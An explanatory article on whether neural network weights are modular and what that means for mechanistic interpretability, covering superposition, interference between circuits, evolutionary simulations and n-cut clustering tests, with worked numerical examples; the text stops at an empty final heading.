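# Modular structure in neural network weights and what it means for mechanistic analysis

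## What does it mean for a network's weights to be modular?

A neural network computes its output from its input using a long list of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody designs the resulting computation, and the weights come without labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover the computation from the trained weights. Loosely speaking, a network is modular if it has parts that an analyst can understand one at a time. Researchers don't yet know how far ordinary trained networks, and language models in particular, have such parts.

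A survey, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), divides reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test those hypotheses. The first step only helps if one can study the parts "in relative isolation", as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues put it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). If the effect of one part depends on the state of every other part, an account of that part alone is incomplete and may be wrong. Checking every pair of parts for interactions also quickly becomes impractical, since a hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and ten thousand form about 50 million. If the parts fall into small groups that barely affect one another, the analyst can ignore most of those pairs. Filan, Casper and colleagues give much the same reason for wanting modular networks in *Clusterability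 in Neural Networks* (2021): an analyst can inspect each module and then combine the findings to understand the whole.

### What happens inside an MLP layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear function of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately and cause most of the difficulty with nonlinearity.

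An MLP layer first multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix, the up-projection, which yields one number for each neuron, called its pre-activation. Each neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function to its pre-activation, and a second matrix, the down-projection, turns the neurons' outputs into a vector that the layer adds to the stream. The simplest common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 on two entries of the stream. If the entries are 3 and 1, the pre-activation is 5 and the neuron outputs 5. If they are 0 and 1, the pre-activation is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. With down-projection weights of 1 and 4, the output of 5 adds 5 to one entry of the stream and 20 to another.

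Both matrices are linear, so the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects, and an analyst can trace each contribution separately. One contribution can change what another does only at the neurons, but there are many of them. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues take apart is tiny by current standards, with four layers of each kind and 67 million parameters, yet each of its MLP layers has 3,072 neurons, four times the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. (Elhage and colleagues describe this ratio as typical.) The two matrices of one such layer hold about 4.7 million weights, and every neuron can mix contributions from anything in the stream.

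### Features, circuits and the shortage of room

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, which is a particular combination of neuron outputs or stream entries. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves in a given orientation. They define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that link them, for instance wheel and window detectors and the weights that combine them into a car detector. The word "circuit" now covers any part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as the part of a language model that looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

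InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to mechanistic analysis because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network holds more features or circuits than it has dimensions or neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When a network had only two dimensions for five features, it represented just the two most important ones if all the features were usually present, but more of them if the features were rare. If five features lie along directions spaced evenly around a plane, a feature with value 1 registers as about 0.31 along each neighbouring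 direction, even when the neighbouring features are absent. This unwanted effect of one feature or computation on another is called interference. A ReLU with a suitable threshold can filter out small false readings, and rare features seldom occur together, so the false readings seldom add up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues also found that a network can hold computations in superposition, such as circuits for the absolute value of a number.

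Researchers often study what a part does by ablation, which means removing it or scaling it down and seeing what changes in the output. Setting the cat-and-car neuron to zero, for example, would show which classifications depend on it. The part can also be a piece of the weights. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of the work by Bushnaq and colleagues, gives the example of the piece that holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France. It should be possible to remove that piece without harming the model on any prompt that does not need the fact. Bushnaq and colleagues note that ablating parts one at a time can mislead, because two parts may push the output in opposite directions, so that removing either one does damage but removing both changes nothing.

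### Three properties that share a name

Researchers use "modular" for at least three different properties.

A network is structurally modular when its weights divide into groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. Filan and colleagues define this property using only the learned weights, not data or activations.

A part of a network is functionally specialised if it matters for one kind of input or task and little for others. Bushnaq and colleagues use "modular" in this sense, to describe a network with "distinct parts that do different things on different inputs".

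Weak nonlinear interaction means the parts barely change each other's effect at the neurons. If one part contributes u to a neuron's pre-activation and another contributes v, and f is the neuron's nonlinearity with f(0) = 0, the interaction is f(u + v) − f(u) − f(v). For a ReLU with u = 3 and v = −2, the separate responses are 3 and 0 but the joint response is 1, so the interaction is −2. With u = 3 and v = 2, the interaction is 0.

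A network can be structurally modular without its modules being strongly specialised in function. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested this directly in networks made of two groups of 25 neurons, with dense connections inside each group and an adjustable fraction of the possible links between them. Each group received its own image of a handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on both digits, but the groups needed to exchange only about one bit to produce it. The standard score for structural modularity, Q, runs from 0 to 0.5 in this set-up. Specialisation was weak on all three of the paper's measures even when Q was above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-links exist, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. These are toy recurrent networks, so the threshold itself probably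 means little for a language model.

Parts of a network can specialise in different tasks even when the network uses them all on every input. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks to apply five arithmetic rules to the same pair of numbers, under a penalty that favours few connections. They silenced the weights one by one and recorded which rules lost accuracy. Keeping only the weights that mattered most for one rule preserved much of the accuracy on that rule and lowered it on the others. The selective weights were mostly in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed shared. Because the network computed all five rules on every input, the experiment leaves open how much the specialised parts interfere at the neurons.

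### Two circuits on four neurons

A layer small enough to check by hand shows how the three properties come apart. It receives two numbers, a and b, and should output |a| + |b|. Circuit A supplies |a| and circuit B supplies |b|. To give the numbers some content, let a be nonzero when a text mentions a landmark and b when it mentions a month, a pairing taken from the example with which Bushnaq and colleagues argue that unrelated circuits should avoid interacting. The layer has four ReLU neurons, and there are two ways to wire it:

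| Neuron | Pre-activation, separate wiring | Pre-activation, shared wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a + b |
| 2 | −a | a − b |
| 3 | b | −a + b |
| 4 | −b | −a − b |

With separate wiring, the output is the sum of the four neurons. Only circuit A uses neurons 1 and 2, only circuit B uses neurons 3 and 4, and the up-projection is block-diagonal, with zeros outside the two blocks. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) treats such a matrix as the perfect case of modular structure.

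With shared wiring, the output is half the sum of the neurons' outputs. Every neuron receives both numbers, each with a weight of 1 or −1, so the weights give no basis for sorting the neurons into groups. The layer gives the right answer whenever one of the numbers is zero, but not when both are nonzero. For a = 3 and b = 2, the pre-activations are 5, 1, −1 and −5, so the neurons output 5, 1, 0 and 0. Half their sum is 3, but the correct answer is 5.

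Now suppose that no text ever mentions both a landmark and a month. Under shared wiring, the two circuits use all the same neurons but never interact on any real input. Specialisation is complete, yet the layer has no structural modularity.

If landmarks instead appear in a tenth of the texts, months appear in a tenth, and half the texts with landmarks also contain months, each circuit is still inactive in nine texts out of ten. Most people would call that specialised. But in half the texts where one circuit is active, the other can corrupt its result, so specialisation is the only one of the three properties that remains.

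Structural modularity can also hold alone. Suppose we return to separate wiring but add a weak weight of 0.1 from b to neuron 1 and one of −0.1 from b to neuron 2. Every text now contains both numbers, with b much larger in magnitude, and neither circuit is specialised any more. A method that uses only the sizes of the weights will still find two groups, since the cross-links are a tenth as strong as the other weights. But b can be large enough for these weak links to have a large effect. For a = 3 and b = −20, neuron 1 receives 3 − 2 = 1, neuron 2 receives −1, and circuit A supplies 1 where it should supply 3. The weights alone show that the circuits are independent in this layer only when the cross-links are exactly zero, because then no neuron receives both numbers.

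The remaining case is weak interaction without either of the other properties. Suppose the wiring is shared, every text contains both numbers, and a constant 10 is added to each pre-activation. As long as |a| + |b| stays below 10, every pre-activation is positive, so the ReLUs pass everything through unchanged and the changes due to a and b add up. One can still recover a, because the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 minus those of neurons 3 and 4 equal 4a. But the neurons now do nothing nonlinear, so the layer can no longer compute an absolute value. Weak interaction is useful to an analyst only where the neurons also compute something nonlinear.

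### Which parts?

Whether the four-neuron layer appears modular also depends on whether an analyst divides it by neurons or by weights. Under shared wiring, with landmarks and months always in separate texts, every neuron responds to both subjects, so an analyst who tests neurons will report no specialisation. On the same data, an analyst who splits the up-projection into the four weights on a and the four weights on b will find two pieces, each of which matters for only one kind of text.

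The discrepancy also appears in trained networks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) tested recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks for double dissociation, in which ablating one part impairs one task but spares another, and ablating a second part does the reverse. In networks with tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, sets of neurons scored 0.00 for a pair of unrelated tasks. Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the score only to 0.08. Allowing a rotation of the activations, so that a part could be a subspace spread over all the neurons, raised it to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. In networks with softplus neurons (a smoothed ReLU), sets of neurons scored 0.59 without any rotation or other linear map.

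This is good evidence that a network can have specialised parts without having specialised neurons. It is much weaker evidence about nonlinear interaction, because the test compares trials of one task with trials of another and so does not show what would happen if both computations ran through the same neurons at once. Even when a rotation separates two computations neatly, the nonlinear function still acts on each neuron, so neurons are worth studying whatever other unit one prefers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues make the related point that an activation function distinguishes the neuron directions from all other directions in the space.

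Researchers have used several units. Filan and colleagues group neurons by their weights. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also groups neurons, but by whether they repeatedly rank among the most important for the same prompts, so its communities reflect joint use and need not match any grouping by weights. Others use features and study the virtual weights between them, the effective direct connections that result from multiplying the matrices in between. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that even a perfect set of features would not make a network readable like a computer program, because the virtual weights have to pass through a residual stream with too few dimensions, which forces them into superposition too. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split each weight matrix into a sum of very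 simple matrices, called subcomponents, and ask which of these are needed to process a given token.

Subcomponents can therefore specialise sharply even when the neurons are heavily mixed and do not cluster. Researchers need to retest a result for one kind of unit before applying it to another.

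## Does interference between unrelated computations push a layer toward modular weights?

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the model's text predictions, so modularity can arise only if it helps those predictions or comes along with something else that does. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that it might help by reducing interference between unrelated computations. Suppose a single MLP layer looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and also does arithmetic on the months of the year. If these two circuits interact at the neurons, each can corrupt the other's result, and the model will sometimes give wrong answers. Training penalises wrong answers, so it should discourage the interaction.

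The argument is meant to ease the worry that the up-projection's subcomponents all interact at the neurons in ways too complicated to analyse. Bushnaq and colleagues can't rule this out, but they expect each subcomponent to interact strongly mainly with others that do the same job, such as closing brackets, and with the few that are active on nearly every token, which presumably interact with almost everything. They make the argument in one paragraph of an appendix, without equations, and leave open how strong the pressure is and exactly what it acts on.

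### Interaction at a single neuron

If circuits A and B contribute u and v to a neuron, their nonlinear interaction is f(u + v) − f(u) − f(v), provided that f(0) = 0. But a neuron may also have a bias, which is a constant that it adds to whatever arrives. With the bias included in f, the resting output f(0) may not be zero, and the interaction becomes

f(u + v) − f(u) − f(v) + f(0).

The last term is there because f(u) and f(v) each contain the resting output f(0), so subtracting both removes it once too often. Here are some cases for a ReLU neuron:

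| u | v | Bias | f(u + v) | f(u) | f(v) | f(0) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a bias, two contributions to a neuron interact if they have opposite signs but not if they have the same sign. A bias of 1 removes that interaction, and a bias of −1 makes contributions of the same sign interact. This is because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. If the neuron stays on one piece whether it receives neither contribution, one of them or both, their effects add up. So two circuits can have large weights on the same neuron without interacting there.

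The interaction between u and v is also never larger than the smaller of their two contributions. Adding v changes a ReLU's output by at most the size of v, and always in the same direction, whether or not u is present. The change with u and the change without it can therefore differ by at most the size of v, and the same reasoning applies to u. This is why weak connections between groups of neurons limit interference between the groups, as long as the signals on those connections stay small.

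Interaction can also be useful. If u and v are each either 0 or 1 and the bias is −1, the neuron outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it computes a logical AND entirely through the interaction. Training should therefore favor weights that suppress interactions between unrelated circuits but keep the useful ones within a circuit.

### How often two circuits meet

Suppose circuit A is active on a fraction p of tokens and circuit B on a fraction q. If they activate independently, both are active on a fraction pq of tokens, and the expected damage per token from sharing neurons is roughly pq times the damage on a token where both are active. For example, two independent circuits that are each active on 1% of tokens are both active on 1 token in 10,000.

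That harm is small compared with the possible benefit of sharing neurons. If a layer has room only for circuit A, leaving out circuit B means bad predictions on 1 token in 100, while putting B on A's neurons risks errors on 1 token in 10,000. Sharing is better unless a collision does about a hundred times as much damage as a missing circuit.

The pressure therefore acts on the product of how much two circuits overlap at the neurons and how often they are active together. For rarely active circuits, this product is tiny even if they share every neuron, as in the four-neuron layer where landmarks and months never appear in the same text. So the argument supports weak interaction on typical text much more strongly than it supports separate weights. By the same estimate, the pressure is strongest on parts that are active on every token. Such a part is active alongside a given 1% circuit on 1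 token in 100, a hundred times as often as another 1% circuit would be. If it still shares neurons with everything else, the interaction is probably useful or very hard to avoid.

The estimate is less reliable if circuits that do unrelated things are not active at independent times. Travel guides, for example, mention both landmarks and opening months. If the landmark and month circuits are each needed on 1 token in 100, and half the tokens that need the first also need the second, then both are needed on 1 token in 200, fifty times as often as independence would suggest. On this reasoning, circuits that share neurons interfere least when they come from contexts that never coincide, so a neuron's several meanings may well have nothing in common.

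The other complication is the number of circuits. With 10,000 independent circuits, each active on 1% of tokens, about 100 are active on a typical token. Any given pair is active together on only 0.01% of tokens, but each active circuit runs alongside about 100 others. A layer could not put all 10,000 on the same few neurons, because some of them would collide on every token. It can keep the errors small if it spreads the overlaps thinly enough, and several theoretical constructions show that this is possible within limits.

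### Sharing neurons with small errors

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must compute the AND of every pair among m yes-or-no features. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, so 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. The paper's design instead assumes that only a few features are present at a time. Each neuron connects to a small random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it turns on when at least two features in its subset are present. To read off the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

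A single neuron in this design is unreliable. Suppose 20 neurons connect to features 1 and 2, and one of them also connects to feature 3. If features 1 and 3 are present and feature 2 is absent, that neuron outputs 1, although the AND of features 1 and 2 is false. The other 19 output 0, so the average is 0.05, which is close enough to the correct value of 0. Hänni and colleagues prove that with suitable subsets the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons. The number of pairs grows as m squared, but the number of neurons needs to grow only about as m to the power 2/3, even when the features overlap in the layer's input.

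Training penalises errors in the output, and a layer can have large interactions at individual neurons without large output errors if enough other neurons outweigh the affected ones. The interference argument therefore implies weak interaction only in whatever the later layers read, not necessarily at each neuron.

Most of the weights in the design are zero. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that this is typical of such constructions, because sparse weights keep irrelevant inputs away from a neuron. But the same paper reports dense circuits in a toy version of the AND problem. Hänni and colleagues themselves prove that all the ANDs can also be read off with small error from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights, in which every neuron connects to every feature. They reasonably conclude that finding a feature in a network's activations is poor evidence that the network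 uses it. Small errors therefore don't require modular or sparse weights, at least in a single layer.

### How noise limits the number of circuits

A transformer has many layers, and the errors of one layer become inputs to the next. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the approach from AND gates to arbitrary small networks packed into one large network. In their scheme, if two small networks share a neuron and are active together, the neuron receives conflicting inputs and gives the wrong output. To correct this, they assign each small-network neuron to several large-network neurons and take the average. Their calculation of how errors pass through several layers was wrong, and Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) replaced it with a modified construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2*.

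The corrected version has T circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network with D neurons per layer, and at most z circuits are active at once. If every circuit had its own neurons, only D/d circuits would fit. The construction is for the case where T is larger than D/d.

The largest errors pass through idle circuits. Suppose circuit A is active, circuit C is idle, and they share a neuron. A's signal appears on that neuron, so anything that reads C's state gets a small false value. C's weights are still in the matrix, so in the next layer they process the false value and write the result onto C's neurons there. Some of those neurons also belong to active circuits, which now receive noise. Each idle circuit adds very little noise, but there are a great many of them, and their combined random error grows as the square root of T.

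Left alone, this noise would multiply by about √(Td/D) per layer. With four times as many circuits as separate neurons allow, it would double in every layer and soon drown out the signal. Linsefors and Bushnaq prevent this with the flat part of the ReLU. They require that an idle circuit ignore small inputs, so that its neurons stay below zero and output nothing. Noise can then pass only through the neurons that active circuits are currently using, and it stays manageable if those are a small fraction of the layer. The result is a limit on the number of circuits:

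T ≲ D² / (z²d²), up to constants and logarithms.

Sharing neurons is attractive because capacity grows with the square of D. Doubling the layer's width allows four times as many circuits, while separate neurons would allow only twice as many. Capacity also falls with the square of z, so doubling the number of circuits active at once cuts it to a quarter. This limit is far below the number of features the layer can store in its activations, which grows exponentially with D as long as nothing has to compute with them.

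Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively conclude that in any network that computes in superposition over several layers, each circuit will use only a small subset of the neurons, because a connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. In Linsefors's early experiments on small networks with one computational layer, training did not produce sparse connections between circuits and neurons until Linsefors added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer. The experiments were unfinished and used a training objective that Linsefors considers unsuitable for studying superposition, so they are weak evidence on their own. But they fit the theory and suggest that single-layer toy models may understate the pressure toward sparse weights.

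### Sparse weights need not be modular

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction with hand-written weights. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer, as long as a switch variable is on. The network has 1,000 neurons per layer and holds 557 circuits of width 4, a little more than twice the 250 that would fit if each had its own neurons.

With one active circuit, the average circuit beat a trivial guess for the first four of five rotations, and with up to three active, for the first three. However, all 557 circuits beat the guess for only the first two rotations when one was active, and for only the first when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit did not beat the guess even for the first rotation. In the later layers, errors grew faster than the theory predicts, apparently because the noise became strong enough to switch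 on neurons of idle circuits, which let more noise through and switched on still more neurons.

Without its constants, the formula would allow 62,500 circuits of this size when one is active at a time. In the discussion of the results, one of the experimenters says the theory works well when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that limit is 250 circuits, exactly the number that fits without any sharing. The quadratic law may still hold for very wide layers, but at a width of 1,000 it is little help in estimating how many circuits a network can hold. The test also used no layers dedicated to removing noise, and such layers might have kept the computation stable for longer.

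The construction spreads each circuit neuron over 6 network neurons, so a circuit uses only 24 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer. But each network neuron serves about 13 circuits, and the allocation ensures that no two circuits overlap in more than one of the 6 places. Each circuit therefore shares neurons with about 75 others, and each of those overlaps with a mostly different set of circuits. The construction also reshuffles the allocation from layer to layer, because errors would build up if the same circuits kept overlapping. So there are no natural boundaries at which to cut the network into groups of neurons. The construction controls noise by spreading the overlaps as evenly as possible, which if anything works against clustering.

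### Complete sharing without any error

In the extreme case, exactly one circuit in the network is active at a time. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) shows that such a network can hold D²/d² circuits with no error. With D = 16 and d = 2, for example, the 16 neurons form 8 blocks of 2, and each circuit corresponds to an ordered pair of blocks, which makes 64 circuits.

To run the circuit for blocks 3 and 5, the network puts the data into block 3. A large negative bias then turns off every block in the next layer except block 5, and the weights from block 3 to block 5 carry out the circuit's first step. In the following layer, another set of weights returns the data to block 3, and the data continues to alternate between the two blocks. The network also needs 8 extra neurons to mark one active block and 3 more to identify the other in binary, which brings the total width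 to 27. Separate neurons for 64 circuits of width 2 would take a width of 128. Loading and unloading the data takes two more layers. Gibson tested a slightly less compact version, with single-layer circuits, that fits 16,384 circuits of width 8 into a width of 1,280, compared with 131,072 if each circuit had its own neurons.

In this network every block connects to every other block, and the weights between each pair of blocks do a separate job. A search for clusters of neurons would find none. Yet unrelated circuits never interfere, because they are never active together. Running the circuit for blocks 3 and 5 at the same time as the circuit for blocks 4 and 6 would give the wrong result, because block 5 would also receive the data in block 4 through weights that belong to a third circuit. Gibson notes that the construction does not directly extend to several circuits active at once.

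Something similar is possible with trained networks. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in a single set of weights and retrieved them individually. They could keep training each one for thousands of steps without much harm to the rest. Here too, the network runs only one model at a time.

A language model is unlikely to be in this situation. It may need grammar, the topic and a fact or two all at once to predict the next word, so z is well above 1. But Gibson's network shows that unrelated circuits can share weights without interfering, since only circuits that are active together can interfere.

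### What produces modules in simulated evolution

Biologists have worked for longer on a very similar question, why gene networks, metabolic networks and brains are structurally modular, and they don't agree on the answer. Selection for good performance alone evidently doesn't produce modularity. When researchers simulate evolution toward one fixed goal, the networks usually come out non-modular. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) adds that even a network that starts out modular soon acquires connections that improve its performance and blur the modules.

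Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed in 2005 that a changing goal can push a network toward modularity. In one of the tasks from this line of work, a network sees eight pixels and has to recognise certain patterns in the left half and in the right half. For a while, the correct answer is "yes" only if there is a pattern on both sides. Then the rule changes, and a pattern on either side is enough. The two subgoals, recognising the patterns in each half, stay the same. Under such conditions the networks evolved a module for each subgoal, and only the connections between modules had to be rewired after each change. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later modelled this process in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009). Their model can be solved exactly and also accounts for the faster evolution seen in the simulations.

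This explanation probably does not carry over to language models. Each training text gives the model a different task, but training minimises the average loss over all of them. That objective hardly changes during training, so training does not favour weights that can be rewired quickly.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that penalising connections is enough to produce modularity, even when the goal never changes. They used the eight-pixel task with the "both sides" rule throughout and ran 50 trials of 25,000 generations for each of two conditions. Selection depended on performance alone in one condition and also favoured short connections in the other, though this second objective counted only a quarter of the time. The modularity score Q reached 0.42 with the connection penalty and 0.18 without it. The best division into two modules separated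 the left pixels from the right in 56% of the trials with the penalty and in none of the trials without it. The networks evolved with the penalty also performed slightly better, and when the rule changed to "either side" they typically adapted within 3 generations, compared with 65 for the other networks.

Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at every combination of modularity and connection cost. They found perfect networks throughout this range, including non-modular ones with high connection costs. This is direct evidence that modular and non-modular weights can perform equally well on this task, so selection for performance alone would not favor either. The connection cost also raised modularity, though by less, on a task that requires information from all eight pixels at once. Modular weights therefore do not always indicate that a task has separable parts.

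Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. This makes the finding more relevant to artificial networks, where neurons have no location, but standard training has no exact equivalent of such a penalty. Weight decay, the usual penalty on weights, shrinks large weights the most and does little to push small ones all the way to zero. The penalty on connections that Shi, Ouyang and Qian used is a closer match.

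The closest biological analogue of the interference argument is in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010). Espinosa-Soto and Wagner simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off. For 500 generations they selected networks that could settle into one pattern of gene activity, and for another 1,500 generations they selected networks that could produce both this pattern and a new one, depending on the starting conditions. The two patterns had the same states for five genes and different states for the other five. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, and the modules tended to match these two sets of genes. This happens because of interference, since a connection between the sets either disturbs the genes that should stay constant or holds back the ones that should change.

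When all ten genes had to change between the patterns, modularity did not increase, although the networks learned both patterns. The genes can then all switch together, and connections between them do no harm. Interference favoured modularity only where one group of genes had to stay the same while another changed, which required some independence between the groups within the same network state. This agrees with the estimate for circuits, in which the harm comes entirely from the occasions when both are active. A 2018 follow-up, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, found that selection for two patterns increased modularity more in sparser networks. If that also holds for trained layers, pressure toward few connections and pressure against interference would strengthen each other, and a layer that is not sparse and is under no pressure to become sparse would show less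 of the effect.

### The case for shared machinery

Unrelated circuits interfere with each other when they share neurons, but related circuits can benefit from sharing. *Rotations in Superposition* speculates that language models may be able to memorise so many facts, even though independent circuits are hard to pack together, because most of the facts are not independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so instead of separate lookups, a network could use one set of neurons for every sequence that should end in "Paris". The post also speculates that memorised facts may need fewer steps than the rotations, which would give errors less time to build up.

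Lucius Bushnaq adds in *Rotations in Superposition* that, in early attempts to decompose models such as GPT-2 Small, it seemed rare to find more rank-one pieces in a layer than the layer has neurons. This is an informal remark about unfinished work, but it would matter considerably if it held, because the constructions are for layers with far more circuits than neurons. If real layers have roughly as many circuits as neurons, or fewer, then neurons are much less scarce and there is less benefit in sharing them. Training could then give separate neurons to circuits that are often active together.

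Even then, the groups might not match the subjects a human reader would choose. A shared "Paris" lookup uses the same neurons for facts about a tower and facts about a government because both lead to the same word. Triggering both at once does little harm because both push the prediction toward "Paris", so the interference argument gives no reason to expect training to separate them.

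## Do trained weights divide into weakly connected groups of neurons?

The interference argument doesn't settle whether trained weights fall into groups, so researchers have measured it. The best-known method, which Filan and colleagues used on image classifiers, treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the neurons, inputs and outputs. Each weight is an edge between two nodes in adjacent layers. The edge's strength is the weight's absolute value, so a weight of −2 connects two nodes as strongly as a weight of 2. The graph leaves out the biases and the sizes of the signals, so it is only a rough guide to how much the groups interact.

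### The normalised cut

To score a division of the neurons into groups, take each group in turn, add up the weight on the edges that leave it, and divide by the group's total weight. The total is the sum of the edge strengths at each of its neurons, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once at each end. Adding these ratios over all the groups gives the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving group i) / (total weight of group i)

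Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The weights from input 1 to output 1 and from input 2 to output 2 are 1, and the two cross weights are 0.1. If we group each input with its strongly connected output, the weights between the two groups sum to 0.2. Each neuron's weights sum to 1.1, so each group's total weight is 2.2, and the n-cut is 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2, or about 0.18.

If the same four weights are rearranged so that both large ones are on input 1, the best division into two groups separates input 2 from the other three neurons. All of input 2's weight leaves its group, which gives a ratio of 1. The other group has a total weight of 4.2, of which 0.2 leaves, which gives a ratio of about 0.05. The n-cut is the sum of the two ratios, about 1.05. Pairing each input with an output, as before, would give an n-cut of 1.20.

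Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's weight that connects it to other groups. The average share is 9% for the first arrangement and 52% for the second.

A real network has too many possible divisions to try them all, but spectral clustering can find a good one approximately. It starts from the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A holds the edge strengths and the diagonal matrix D holds each neuron's total edge strength. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues give similar values to strongly connected neurons. To find k groups, the algorithm takes the first k eigenvectors, uses their values for each neuron as the coordinates of a point, and looks for k clusters of points. In the first arrangement above, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't separate them. The second is 1 on one strongly connected pair and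 −1 on the other, which gives the correct division.

### Why compare with shuffled weights?

A low n-cut by itself is weak evidence of modularity. Spectral clustering always returns groups, and a network in which most weights are zero is easier to divide than a dense one, even if its nonzero weights are placed randomly. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, cluster the shuffled network in the same way, and repeat this many times. Shuffling keeps the same weights in each layer, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than nearly all the shuffled copies, the difference must come from how training arranged the weights.

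There are six ways to place two large weights in the four-neuron layer. Two of them give an n-cut of 0.18 and four give 1.05, so a third of all shuffles would match the modular arrangement, and comparing the layer with its shuffles would prove nothing. But a layer that connects 256 neurons to 256 others has 65,536 weights, so a random shuffle has essentially no chance of producing a clean division.

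*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of the 2021 paper, applied the test to fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After ordinary training, the networks were pruned to remove 90% of their weights. The paper divided each network into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffles. The n-cut was lower than in every shuffle for seven of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, all ten trained on pictures of clothing, and one of ten trained on small photographs. Five of the photograph networks had a higher n-cut than all their shuffles. When the networks were trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, the counts were ten, ten and nine. This is surprising because dropout should encourage a neuron to spread its weight over many others in case some are missing.

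Filan and colleagues later tested more kinds of network, using 12 groups and 50 shuffles. The table converts some of their n-cuts into the average share of a group's weight that goes to other groups. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels instead of single neurons. VGG is a larger convolutional design.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
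|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, pruned | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, dropout and pruning | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, dropout | 74% | 69% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, dropout and pruning | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

The shuffle test shows that some networks have more structure than chance would produce, but it can make a small difference look large. In the pruned digit classifiers, 74% of a typical group's weight goes to other groups. With 12 equal groups and no structure, the share would be 92%. The 2020 paper fairly describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". An analyst who studied one of these groups alone would ignore most of its connection weight.

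Six larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the margins are again small. In VGG-16, 65% of a typical group's connection weight goes to neurons outside the group, compared with 68% after shuffling. For Inception-V3, the figures are 24.2% and 24.5%. That network is quite modular, but almost all of its modularity comes from the layout of its layers, which shuffling doesn't change.

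### What makes the weights cluster?

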